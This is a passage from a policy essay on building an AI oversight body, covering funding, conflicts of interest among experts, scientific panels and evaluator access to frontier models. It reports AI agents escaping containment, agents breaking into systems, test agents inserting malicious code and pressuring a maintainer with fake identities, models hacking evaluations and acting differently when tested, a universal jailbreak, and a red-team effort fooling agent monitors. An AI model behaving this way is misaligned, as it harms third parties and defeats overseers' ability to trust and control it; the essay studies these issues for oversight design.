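Three of the Gujarat changes would carry over to AI fairly easily. A public office could assign the auditors, a common fund could pay them a fixed rate, and a second team could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests. These back-checks might be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can store an exact copy of the tested model, while a chimney's smoke changes by the hour. The House draft comes close to back-checks by letting the director order an extra audit to reproduce earlier findings. But the developer would have to obtain that audit itself, and the draft doesn't require the checks to be random.

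An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy, because an auditor who judges whether a company's safety plan is adequate produces no number that a second team can measure again. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing frontier models at all. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. With only a few qualified AI auditors, random assignment would soon send the same ones back to the same developers. That might be acceptable as long as the developer cannot end the assignment. An auditor needs time to learn a complicated company, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

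*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would adopt two of the changes by assigning auditors and funding them from pooled fees. One aim is to give new audit firms a steady income so that they don't have to rely on developers for their first contracts. But developers could choose whether to pay the fees, whereas plants in the Gujarat lottery could not opt out. Unless Congress makes the fees mandatory, the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to join.

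AI Frontiers would rely on compulsory liability insurance instead. A developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that ignored a danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to look closely that an auditor doesn't have. This could work well for accidents of moderate size, but it would work less well for the disasters that worry people most, because an insurer can't lose more than it has.

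### Company money for tools only

Voluntary gifts carry the same danger as letting customers choose their auditor, though less visibly. In 2001 the foundation behind the international accounting standards asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron asked, through its auditor, whether a gift would bring access to the people in charge, according to an email that a Senate inquiry later made public. Enron collapsed that December. The next year, Congress replaced voluntary contributions to the American accounting standards board with a compulsory fee on listed companies.

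Nguyen and colleagues would spend company money on shared testing tools, which would make different evaluators' results easier to compare, and none of it on standards. Each developer would also sign a single agreement to provide several years of both funding and access to its models, including models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly stop providing one while continuing the other.

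Separating tools from standards is sensible, though they can't always be clearly separated. Whoever builds a test partly decides what it can detect, so companies that paid for all the tools could still shape the results. The ban on company money also seems too broad if it covers compulsory fees. A developer that must pay the same amount whatever the standard requires gains no more influence from the fee than from its taxes. The ban makes more sense for donations, and compulsory fees could supply some of the neutral money needed.

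Philanthropy is a possible but small source of money. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which a former OpenAI policy researcher founded to promote outside audits, had raised $7.5 million when it launched, according to The Decoder. That would pay seven engineers for a year at Thomas's benchmark. Some of the money came from employees of AI companies. A pooled fund could collect more and depend less on any one donor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one under an independent nonprofit, with published criteria for who counts as an independent assessor. Donors could not pick their own assessor, though they could presumably still stop giving.

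### A levy on computing

Thomas would charge cloud providers, rather than developers, a small percentage of spending on computing. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers, spreading it widely enough that the body wouldn't depend much on any one developer's money. The charge would also cover foreign and freely downloadable models when they run on American machines, even if their makers never paid an American fee.

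The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate for the levy. If customers spent $200 billion a year on the computing it covers, a rate of 0.05% would raise $100 million. With limits of 0.03% and 0.1%, the budget could range from $60 million to $200 million, and a hostile official could not cut it below $60 million without a new law. Thomas designed the levy for his private standards body, but it would work equally well for a public one.

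Cloud providers have their own stake in AI, however. Google sells computing and builds frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft have large investments in developers. They could not withhold the levy, but they would lobby over the rate and what counts as computing. The law would also have to cover developers' own data centres, or the largest companies would escape the levy while their smaller competitors paid it. Hospitals and universities that rent ordinary servers would also pay a little towards a problem they did not create, unless Congress limited the levy to specialised AI chips.

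The levy would also tie the body's income to how much computing the industry buys. This would give the body more money when it had more models to test, but recommending a slowdown would mean recommending a cut in its own budget. A maximum rate would not solve this problem, but a fixed minimum in dollars would help.

### A fund that nobody votes on

An endowment would avoid yearly bargaining over funding. To spend $100 million a year while withdrawing a cautious 4%, the body would need about $2.5 billion, or roughly two weeks of Anthropic's revenue. Developers could even supply the money, because a company that has made a single irrevocable payment can't threaten to withhold it later. But testing costs may grow much faster than the investments, in which case the body would soon have to ask for more.

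A standing fund, which receives money by law every year without a new vote, doesn't need a large sum of capital. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has this kind of funding. It draws money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal maximum, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum by almost half.

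Congress had protected the bureau's funding from later Congresses but had not planned for a director who did not want the money. Since *Slaughter*, a president could put a similar director in charge of almost any AI regulator. A law could make the payments automatic, but it is difficult to force an unwilling director to spend the money well.

A modest reserve may be more realistic than either. If the body could hold a year's worth of compulsory fees, it could keep testing through a shutdown or one hostile budget, and Congress would still review its spending. The House draft would nearly allow this, since the centre could carry over unspent fees from one year to the next. But the draft limits fees to the centre's costs, so its sponsors would need to specify that building a reserve counts as a cost.

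## How could companies and independent scientists be heard without taking control?

Companies and independent scientists could have a real say in an oversight body while its members alone voted on decisions. Developers know things that the body needs to know, and scientists can tell it when developers are wrong. Neither needs a vote for that. "A seat at the table" can mean any of three things:

- Information rights: the participant may see drafts, test results or records.
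- A voice: the participant may give evidence or advice, and the body has to consider it.
- A vote: the participant helps make the decision.

A company with a seat on a standards body's board has information, a voice and a vote, whereas a manufacturer that helps investigate a plane crash has some information and a voice but no vote on the cause. A voice is of little use without information, because a scientist who sees only a summary of the test results can comment only on what somebody else chose to include.

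### Five ways to hear from companies

Published comments are the most open way for companies and scientists to be heard. Under ordinary federal procedure, an agency publishes a draft rule, takes written comments for a month or two, and must answer the significant ones in the final version. An AI body would learn from the comments what a rule would cost, which requirements engineers can't meet, and where developers disagree. Rival companies and university researchers can read the comments and correct misleading claims in them.

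Companies have more influence while officials are drafting a rule than after they propose it. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues found in 2011 that before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed its rules on toxic air pollutants, it had about 170 times as many informal contacts with industry as with public-interest groups. An AI law could require officials to log these contacts and publish the log with the draft rule.

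Advisory committees let officials question company engineers in front of the companies' critics. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees that advise the executive branch. It requires agencies to announce committee meetings in advance, normally hold them in public, and release the minutes and papers. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, but courts have disagreed about whether anyone can sue over an unbalanced committee.

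The act has other gaps that matter for AI. Officials can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or national security, and a discussion of a frontier model would often involve both. Subcommittees that report only to the main committee are usually exempt from the open-meeting rules, so a committee can shift its substantive work to them. The act also doesn't cover panels that advise Congress, so a congressional AI office would need its own rules.

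In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company. Civil-rights groups and academics also had seats, but it was hard for them to outweigh the companies that sold AI or its hardware. The board ended in January 2025, when the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

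A technical committee works out details, such as how many times testers should try a task before concluding that a model can't do it. Developers' engineers are especially useful here, but technical choices can also decide policy. If the committee limits testers to ten attempts, a model that succeeds once in every hundred will be judged incapable about nine times out of ten. The body's own staff should therefore chair the committee and publish the options it rejected. At the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid, power companies and other interested groups also vote on draft standards. An AI body could use company engineers in the same way without holding such a vote.

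Seconded staff are company employees who work for the body for a while and then go back. Thomas would use them on the technical committees that draft his private standards body's rules, alongside permanent staff who answer to its board. They would bring recent knowledge that permanent staff lose after a few years away from a developer. But their loyalties would be divided, and they would take knowledge back to their companies, including how the body designs its secret tests. A public body could keep them off secret tests and any work that affects their own company more than its rivals. It would also need a way to pay them, since federal law generally stops outside employers from topping up an official's salary. Congress has made exceptions, such as one for staff exchanges between companies and the Defense Department.

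### Licensed safety officers

Thomas proposes that each developer name safety officers, who would form an industry-wide standing committee. His model is the electricity corporation's Reliability and Security Technical Committee, on which industry experts can warn the corporation's board directly about new risks. Officers who sign off on required tests might also need a licence from the standards body. They would then be personally accountable for what they signed, and could take the licence to another employer, as actuaries and lawyers do.

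The committee could reveal problems that no single developer's report would. For example, officers at three companies may each see a model behave better when it recognises a test, and each may treat it as an oddity until they share their findings.

But developers would still choose and pay these officers, and could dismiss them. Boeing's in-house certifiers were in much the same position. A licence protects officers only if losing it would be worse for them than angering their employer. It would help to give officers a duty to report serious dangers directly to the regulator, as British pension-scheme actuaries must do for serious breaches of the law, and to require a developer that dismissed an officer to explain why.

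Meetings between competitors carry a different risk, because the officers could quietly agree on a lenient reading of the rules. Thomas would have Congress exempt safety coordination from antitrust law, which would make it more important for the regulator's staff to attend.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains similar provisions for roles inside each company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must specify who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An American law should probably include the same resource requirement, since an officer without computing power can't rerun a suspicious test.

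### Do financial ties change experts' votes?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency doesn't have to follow the votes, but it records them, so researchers can compare members' votes with their ties to drug companies. Those ties used to be common. Public Citizen cites a newspaper investigation that found at least one voting member with a conflict of interest at 92% of drug-panel meetings between January 1998 and June 2000.

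Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. The sponsor is the company that wants approval for its drug. Compared with members who had no ties:

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 times as high |
| Seat on the sponsor's advisory board, and on no competitor's | 4.97 times as high |
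| To both the sponsor and its competitors | No detectable difference |

At these odds, if a member with no ties would vote for the sponsor 60% of the time, a member tied only to the sponsor would do so about 69% of the time, and one who sat only on its advisory board about 88% of the time. Consulting was the most common tie, at 34% of reported conflicts, followed by owning shares or another stake (25%) and paid speaking (19%), according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016).

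The numbers don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may invite experts who already like its work. Whoever picks the panel should worry in either case, since the votes are skewed in the same direction. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If companies choose sympathetic experts, making an expert resign from an advisory board just before the meeting wouldn't remove the bias.

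Later studies found weaker links or none. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) looked at 476 votes on stomach, bowel and liver drugs between 1998 and 2018 and found no significant link between ties and votes. Its sample was too small to settle the question. The results are compatible with odds of a favourable vote anywhere from roughly half the usual to more than double, a range that includes Pham-Kanter's 1.49. But the paper also cites two other studies that found no link, one of cancer drugs from 2000 to 2014 and one of all the FDA's panels from 2008 to 2014.

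One possible reason is that Congress tightened the rules in 2007. It limited waivers to experts whom a panel needed, and generally excluded anyone with more than $50,000 at stake. On the panel that Khan and colleagues studied, members with a conflict cast about a third of the votes before 2006 and about a tenth or less afterwards.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (James Cooper and a co-author, 2019) found that excluding members with conflicts under the stricter rules sharply reduced the panels' average expertise, and that votes for approval then went up. Members who had a conflict under the FDA's own narrow definition showed a weak tendency to favour approval, while those who had one under a broader definition were less likely to favour it. An expert's level of knowledge predicted their vote better than either kind of conflict.

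It seems sensible to keep experts tied to only one developer out of decisions about its models, and to be less strict with experts who have worked with several. But the comparison with drug panels is limited, because a drug panel judges one company's product, which competitors may be happy to see fail. An AI panel would often advise on rules that every developer would like to weaken, and on those questions ties to several companies would not cancel out.

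An AI panel with seats for consumer groups or think tanks should also ask who funds them. FDA panels include patient and consumer representatives, many of whom help run advocacy groups. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At about 11% of the meetings, the group had money from the sponsor of the product under review. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes. The public often couldn't have known about them, because many representatives' affiliations went unmentioned at meetings and the FDA has never published the waivers that cover this kind of tie.

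### A committee the regulator has to consult

The FDA can usually choose whether to consult an advisory panel. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) found that the agency mostly followed its panels between 2010 and 2021 but consulted them less and less. When they disagreed, it was usually the agency that wanted to approve a drug and the panel that didn't. An agency with this choice can avoid asking for advice when it expects an unwelcome answer.

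Congress dealt with this problem in nuclear power in 1957. The year before, scientific advisers had told the Atomic Energy Commission that they lacked the evidence to be sure a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe there. The commission kept their report from the public and allowed construction. Congress responded by writing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law. The committee must review reactor licence applications and publish its reports, leaving out only what is secret. It has up to 15 members, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now appoints for four-year terms.

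The NRC can overrule the committee, but the committee's objection will already be on the public record, where opponents, courts and journalists can find it. The committee has also improved reactors directly. NuScale changed the design of its first small reactor after committee members pointed out in 2020 that water with too little boron could flow back into the core after some accidents. Boron slows the nuclear reaction, so the reactor might have restarted.

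A legal duty to consult doesn't protect a committee's staff or the scope of its work. In his May 2025 order on nuclear licensing, President Trump told the NRC to reduce the committee to the legal minimum and focus it on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues, and the commission narrowed the committee's reviews this November. There is a fair case for this, since a full review of a familiar design takes time and may find nothing. But the NRC decides what counts as novel, so it has regained some of the choice that Congress took away in 1957. An AI law could avoid this by letting the scientists decide which models need a full review.

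### The EU's panel and its alerts

The European Union has gone further by letting scientists start the process themselves. Its main AI law, the AI Act, set up a scientific panel to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission chose 60 experts from an open call and appointed them in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Each EU country should have one to three experts on the panel, and at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or a few closely linked countries. The Commission says most of them work in universities, and it publishes their declarations of interest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

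The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk", a classification that brings extra duties for the developer. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes.

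The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. A majority of the whole panel, so 31 of the 60 experts, must support an alert.
2. The AI Office then has two weeks to act or close the case, but the two weeks begin only once it considers the alert complete.
3. A third of the experts can authorise a colleague to ask for a developer's documents. The AI Office can refuse, but must give reasons.
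4. If it agrees, only the expert in charge of the task and up to two colleagues see the documents.

The thresholds sensibly allow 20 scientists to request evidence before 31 have to agree on what it means. The weakness is that the regulation provides pay for tasks the AI Office requests, but apparently not for alerts the experts prepare on their own initiative. The AI Office may therefore find it easier to get the panel to work on subjects the office has chosen than on ones it has overlooked.

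So far the panel has worked mainly through the AI Office. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. The office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to list every case in which a model had escaped containment and to say what they had changed since, with panel members contributing to the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, lists no alerts. The panel's power to issue them remains untested, though that isn't necessarily a failure after less than six months.

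Companies have a separate outlet, the Advisory Forum, which also includes civil society and academia. The forum's members elected two co-chairs in November, one for commercial views and one for non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Keeping the forum separate lets readers tell whether advice came from scientists or from an interest group.

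### The UN panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider membership and much less power. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. The Secretary-General proposed them from applicants to an open call, with no more than two from any country or employer. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel, and the journalist Maria Ressa.

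The UN panel mostly summarises existing research for governments, and it can't demand a company's records. On 1 July 2026 it published a preliminary report on AI's opportunities and risks. The panel's main worry, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. On 21 September it published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel thought the developers had overlooked basic security, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

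Two months from the companies' disclosure to a scientific assessment is fast compared with the UN's climate panel, which takes six or seven years over each full round of reports and has governments approve its summaries line by line. The AI panel avoids that delay, but its short briefs get less scientific checking than its annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out. Governments failed to agree on detailed working rules, so the panel's founding resolution leaves many of them open.

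Members of the UN's AI panel have already faced questions about conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

### When the best experts have a stake

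A body limited to scientists with no connection to developers would have few to choose from. Companies pay for much AI research, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the people who can test frontier models well increasingly work for them. Many who have left still own company shares worth more than they could earn in government. There are four main ways to deal with this.

Requiring experts to disclose conflicts of interest excludes nobody, but it is a weak safeguard by itself. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more when the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure works better when somebody acts on it, for instance by giving the case to another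 expert.

Recusal, or standing aside from a particular decision, works well for a dispute about one company's model but badly for general rules. A scientist with shares in one leading developer has a stake in nearly every rule for the industry and would have to sit out most of the important meetings.

Divestment means selling the shares. The NRC already bars many of its staff from owning shares in companies on an official list. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice, and a sale may bring a large tax bill. Federal law lets officials who have to sell postpone that tax, but it excludes part-time advisers, the people a scientific panel would want. Congress could extend the relief to them fairly cheaply.

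Waiting periods can apply before or after service. A ban on joining a developer for two years afterwards reduces the temptation to please a future employer, though it may put off younger researchers unless the body keeps paying them. A waiting period beforehand deprives the body of more expertise. During their term, the EU bars its panellists from working for a developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The regulation does not require a gap beforehand or ban owning shares outright. One panellist, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in October 2024 and now campaigns for outside audits of developers. A two-year gap would have kept Brundage off the panel in June 2026.

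The rules should be stricter for people with more power in the body. Voting members could be required to sell their shares in AI developers and to observe a waiting period before joining the body and after leaving it. Scientists on an advisory panel could also be required to give up shares in developers and consulting work for them, but they could join straight from a company if they took no part in its cases for two years. Scientists who still work for developers could give evidence, with their employer named.

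### How exclusion rules can reshape a panel

Officials can also use conflict-of-interest rules to remove inconvenient experts. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists with EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that people who depend on an agency for money can't advise it independently, which is a reasonable worry in principle. But his directive didn't bar scientists who took money from the industries the EPA regulates, and it exempted state, local and tribal governments with EPA grants.

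The directive mainly affected university researchers, because the EPA is a major funder of pollution research. Some gave up their seats and others their grants. In 2020 two federal courts ruled against it, largely because the EPA hadn't properly explained why it was departing from existing ethics rules, which allowed such grants.

The fight over the EPA's advisers continued under both parties. In 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed everyone on the agency's two main science panels. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed their successors, without needing a conflict-of-interest rule to do so.

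An AI panel could be treated the same way. A future administration could bar anyone with a federal research grant while allowing developers' paid advisers to serve. It could also exclude anyone funded by philanthropists who have invested in AI companies, the kind of link Ahmed reported. Members should disclose such links, but these donors support a good deal of independent safety research, so a complete ban would remove many of the people most willing to criticise developers. Conversely, a ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would leave the panel with little experience of how companies train models.

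Congress could make this harder by writing the conflict-of-interest rules into law. The rules would treat government, company and philanthropic money alike, and any changes to them would apply only to new appointments. An ethics officer outside the body could decide individual cases and publish the reasons.

### One way to divide the rights

A workable division would give developers a voice, scientists a voice that the body must answer, and members all the votes:

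| Group | Information | Voice | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Draft rules, general test methods, findings on their own models | Published comments, technical committees, safety officers | None |
| Scientific panel | All test results, and company records on request | Reviews of major rules, plus alerts at any time | Only on its own reports and alerts |
| Members of the body | Everything | Public reasons for each decision | All binding decisions |

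The panel might have 15 scientists. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, could nominate three candidates for each seat, and the body's members could choose one to serve a single six-year term. Any five of the scientists could request records, and any eight could issue an alert. The body's members would have to vote on the alert within two weeks and publish their reasons.

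Suppose safety officers at two developers report that their newest models behave better when they recognise a test. Five scientists ask for the logs. After reading them, eight scientists support an alert calling for longer tests in more realistic conditions. The developers reply in writing that this would delay releases by a month. The body's members then vote. If they side with the developers, their reasons and the scientists' warning are both public, except for details that would help an attacker, so anyone can compare them.

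The arrangement has several weak points. Members could answer every alert with the same generic paragraph, and nobody could make them take the science seriously. A president could dismiss the panel, as happened to the EPA's advisers, unless Congress put it in the legislative branch, but there the panel would have a harder time compelling companies to hand over records. Limiting scientists to one term would remove the temptation to please whoever reappoints them, but it would quickly use up the small supply of experts.

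Lack of time may be the main practical difficulty for independent scientists. Members of an advisory panel usually have other jobs, while developers can assign full-time staff to every draft rule. Unless the scientists were paid for their time and had their own analysts, most of the advice the body received would still come from companies.

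## Could it learn enough about the models to judge them?

An oversight body could learn enough to judge some dangers of frontier models, such as how much they help hackers, if the law gave it access and Congress paid for good testers. It would find it much harder to judge whether a model will behave as well in use as it does in tests. Without its own access and expertise, even a body with balanced membership and secure funding would mostly repeat what developers told it.

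### What testers can see today

Good access to a model includes time to test it, the right versions and the right records. Testers who get only the customer version can check whether its safeguards hold. With a version that lacks the filters for dangerous requests, they can find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. Records of the model's training and its use inside the company can reveal misbehaviour that no tester thought to look for.

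Developers decide how much access to provide. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers grant it under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, the longest continuous access an outside evaluator had before a release was more than three weeks at one developer and more than two weeks at another.

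Some recent arrangements give evaluators more access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with pilots for METR and three other groups, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of those groups are Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce, which is sending a team for six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised.

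Evaluators need no permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three covered DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models with downloadable weights. A public body that could test only downloadable models would learn about new dangers late. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent downloadable models were as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

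A legal right to access would remove the need for a developer's permission. It could also cover versions without filters and models that the company uses only internally. But testers would still need to know what to ask for and have time to use it. OpenAI proposed in June that CAISSI be required to evaluate models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this plan would not have let the centre block a release, and that developers could have gone ahead if it missed its deadline. A right to access would therefore have been of little use to a centre with too few staff to finish on time.

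### The UK institute

AISI is the leading example of a government tester. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced it in November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*) and has no regulatory power. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at about 100 in May and its government funding at £360 million. Companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models.

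Even so, its researchers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. According to Gadinis, they had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and discovered a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. They made the jailbreak public, he writes. They also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled hacker would usually need.

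AISI has changed at least the details of what companies release. Its researchers tell companies about the weaknesses they find, and the companies try to fix them and report back. The UK government also says that developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. It is harder to find a company that delayed or cancelled a release because of AISI's findings. Anthropic let AISI test its Mythos model in April, and AISI published its results six days after the model was announced, but Anthropic had already decided not to release it to the public. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 despite the jailbreak.

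AISI's lack of power may make companies more willing to cooperate, since a bad result has few consequences for them. It also lets a company decide for itself whether a fix is good enough.

### METR's work at four companies

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had about a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also shared private information, such as how they used the models internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

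METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if people were determined to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model and trying to beat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR thinks they would find it very difficult to beat the monitors. A tester who could only send prompts to a finished product could not have done this experiment.

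The project assessed companies at a particular time, whether or not they were about to release anything. METR thinks repeating such assessments periodically is much more promising for these risks than the usual check of one model at release. A public body could copy this approach, which would also cover accidents during internal testing, such as the escape of OpenAI's agent.

### Who would do the testing?

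CAISSI has much less money than its British counterpart. The New York Times put its funding at about $10 million this year, while IFP, a think tank, put its operating budget at $15 million. The British funding total appears to cover several years, so the yearly gap is smaller than it looks but still large. In July Jay Obernolte proposed raising CAISSI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet tell what the centre would need, according to FedScoop.

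CAISSI's careers page, updated on 30 September, describes the teams as small but gives no headcount. None of the six was hiring. All employees must be US citizens, which probably makes security clearances easier but excludes many of the field's specialists. AISI is more flexible about nationality, and an American leads its team that simulates attacks.

Pay is a problem in both countries. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. In the United States, federal hiring rules also make it hard to recruit technical experts quickly and keep them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Some of AISI's staff call their time there a "tour of duty". Because these tours are short, many testers will soon be looking for their next job,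 often at the companies they test.

The body would not need very many testers, but recruiting them would be the harder part. A team of six working year-round at each of five developers would take 30 people. AISI already employs more than three times as many, though not all of them test models.

### How tests mislead

A test becomes useless for comparing models once nearly all of them pass it. Testers then need harder tasks, which take longer to write and check. METR found this spring that agents could already finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least when the results were easy to verify. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills used in AI research were also getting harder to measure.

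METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would allow a regulator to limit the pace of progress. If the regulator set the limit at 2.5 times the earlier rate, it could not be confident whether Anthropic was exceeding it.

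Tests can also miss abilities. A model may fail a test because it lacks a skill, or because the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or confusing instructions. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, testers can say with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in less than about 1% of such runs. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 incidents for an agent that does a million similar tasks.

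Cheating can cause the opposite error by making a model look more capable than it is. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, for example by hacking the evaluation. Testers who only count successes will miss this, so somebody has to read the record of what the model did.

A model may also recognise a test and act differently. Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. A regulator could use more realistic tests. It could also examine how models behave in ordinary work, but it would need the developer's logs to do so.

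Over the summer, AISI discovered by accident that AI agents it was testing had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access and with the developers' cyber filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 such actions across ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

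The incident also shows the risks a regulator would take on by testing models itself. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff noticed it only on 28 July, when they spotted unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI admitted that it had not been monitoring the exercise live, and that faulty instructions had led some agents to treat the task as impossible within the rules. It is adding live monitoring and stricter limits on internet access, and wants METR to review the incident. Any public body that tests models without their filters would need similar precautions and an outsider to investigate its accidents.

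### Findings that are dangerous to publish

A report that explains how a model helped design a biological weapon could help someone build one. Nguyen and colleagues add that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. To guard against leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and the few researchers who work on an unreleased model refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

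Trade secrets are harder to judge, because a company may want to hide a fact for good or bad reasons. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since the assessment covered how the company does research, but readers cannot check it. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

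A public body should decide on redactions after hearing the developer's objections. It could publish which model versions it tested, which dangers it tested for, what it concluded and how confident it was, and give a reason for each omission. Khan suggests a related arrangement for companies' own safety reports, in which the regulator gets a full confidential copy and someone settles disputes over what to withhold.

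A government can also misuse secrecy. The president controls most classification, so an administration could hide an embarrassing finding by classifying it on national security grounds. The law could reduce this risk by requiring that every full report go to the senior members of both parties on the relevant congressional committees.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, and AISI also warned the software platform GitHub before disclosing its incident. But the delay should have a fixed limit, or a developer could postpone a report by never finishing the repair.

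### A 45-day review

Suppose a law gives an AI board 45 days to review each frontier model and lets the developer release the model if the board has not decided by then. Halden, a fictional developer, has just trained a model called Tern 3.

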